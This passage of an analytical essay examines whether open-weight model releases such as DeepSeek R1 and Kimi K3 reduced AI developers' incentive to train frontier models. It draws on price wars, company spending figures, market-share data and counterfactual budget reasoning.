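心怡 traces the decision to a price war that DeepSeek began in May 2024 by charging about a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's price. Within two weeks, Alibaba had cut prices by up to 97% and Baidu had made its main models free. Large companies could recover their losses by selling cloud services. Start-ups had no such income, and serving a model often cost them more than the large companies charged.

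01.AI's decision fits the prediction that cheap alternatives discourage newcomers and trailing developers before they discourage leaders. But it doesn't isolate the effect of open weights, because large companies with other businesses also drove prices down. R1 came out in the same month as the decision, so it can't explain the eight months of low prices before then. Alibaba gained the team, so some of the lost training may have continued there.

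The companies that survived later raised their prices. In one survey of 17 Chinese suppliers, more than 70% were charging more in August 2025. Zhipu raised its API prices by 67% to 100% when it launched GLM-5 in February 2026, and Moonshot matched Anthropic's standard price for Claude Sonnet with Kimi K3. When weaker developers leave, training can become more worthwhile for those that remain, even if they publish their weights.

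An open release may keep many companies from ever planning to train a large model. The legal company Harvey, for example, adapted the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead of training one from scratch. A count of cancelled training runs would miss them, because companies rarely announce models they decided not to build.

The leading developers increased their spending. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure nearly tripled in 2025 to $7.33 billion, according to the leaked draft. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, Taboga reports, so the collapse in chip demand that investors feared after R1 hadn't happened. These figures reflect serving customers as well as training, so they don't show exactly how much more training the leading developers did.

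### Why the leaders kept spending

The growing market can explain much of the increase in spending. Anthropic's computing bill grew enormously between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue grew faster, so the bill went from about 1.6 times revenue to about 0.6 times.

Growth in total traffic can also outweigh a large loss of market share. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of tokens passing through Vercel, another service that connects users to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The closed share therefore fell from 93% to 44%, but closed models would still have handled as many tokens as before if total traffic had grown by a factor of 2.1.

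Current revenue is a weaker explanation for OpenAI. 心怡 reports that the company's internal forecasts showed it using up about $218 billion in cash between 2026 and 2029 before starting to generate cash in 2030. That plan depends on the market becoming much larger or AI becoming much more capable.

Anthropic's filing gives some support to the second possibility. Mowshowitz reads the company's central business plan as using each AI model to help build a better one. Anthropic also says it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A developer that believes this may keep training even if open releases leave its current models earning little, because it still hopes for a much larger reward later.

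Hope for more capable AI and fear of closed rivals are hard to separate as motives for investment. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry did too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI racing to raise money to secure chips, data centres and staff before each other. Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion at the same time. A developer facing such rivals can't safely save money by skipping a model, whatever open-weight publishers do.

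Products built around a model can also protect the income that pays for training. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that switching costs do this for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. PitchBook put the tool's annual revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of coding by large companies at 54%. But $2.5 billion is only about 5% of Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue, so sales of the tool itself can't pay for much of the company's training.

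Selling complementary products doesn't always strengthen the incentive to train a model, either. Google's new agent for office work chooses between Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which Patience points out lets Google compete for customers without having the best model. A company that earns its money from the agent loses less if its own model falls behind.

Investors have also put money into businesses that benefit from open models. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion. The following month, Nvidia agreed to pay nearly $13 billion for Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights. Free models can make these businesses more valuable while reducing what model sellers earn.

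### The budget nobody sees

Rising spending on training doesn't show that open releases had no effect, because spending might have risen more without them. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on training this year and would have spent $12 billion next year without an open release. After the release, it spends $10 billion instead. Outsiders see its budget double, but the release has reduced it by $2 billion. Nobody can observe the $12 billion, and even the developer may never have calculated it.

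The best substitute would be dated internal forecasts from just before and just after an unexpected release, with training, research and serving listed separately. They would help to separate the explanations:

| Reason for continued spending | What the forecasts would show |
|---|---|
| A growing market | Training budgets rise and fall with expected sales |
| Fear of closed rivals | Budgets react more to a closed release than to an equally strong open one |
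| Hopes for much more capable AI | Budgets hold steady when expected sales over the next few years fall |
| Complementary products | Developers with other products keep their budgets after a release that leads others to cut |

Zhou reports that in June 2026, US export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, temporarily removing a closed rival to OpenAI. A cut in OpenAI's planned training during those weeks would suggest that fear of competition from Anthropic had been driving part of it. But the restrictions were soon lifted, and a developer is unlikely to change a long-term budget because of a short interruption.

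Researchers could also compare changes in training spending across different kinds of work. Kimi K3 beat closed models at web-page code but trailed Claude Fable 5 at office work. Suppose a developer had been spending $1 billion on training for each, and after the release it raises spending to $1.2 billion for web-page code and $1.5 billion for office work. If spending on both would otherwise have grown equally, the release caused the $300 million difference. But the developer might have moved money from web-page code to office work without reducing its total spending. Much training also improves performance at both, so developers may not be able to separate the costs.

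Any effect of Kimi K3 on training may also take years to appear, because developers had already committed to much of the computing power they will use in 2027. A cut in training would probably show in new contracts for computing power well before it showed in the number or size of new models.
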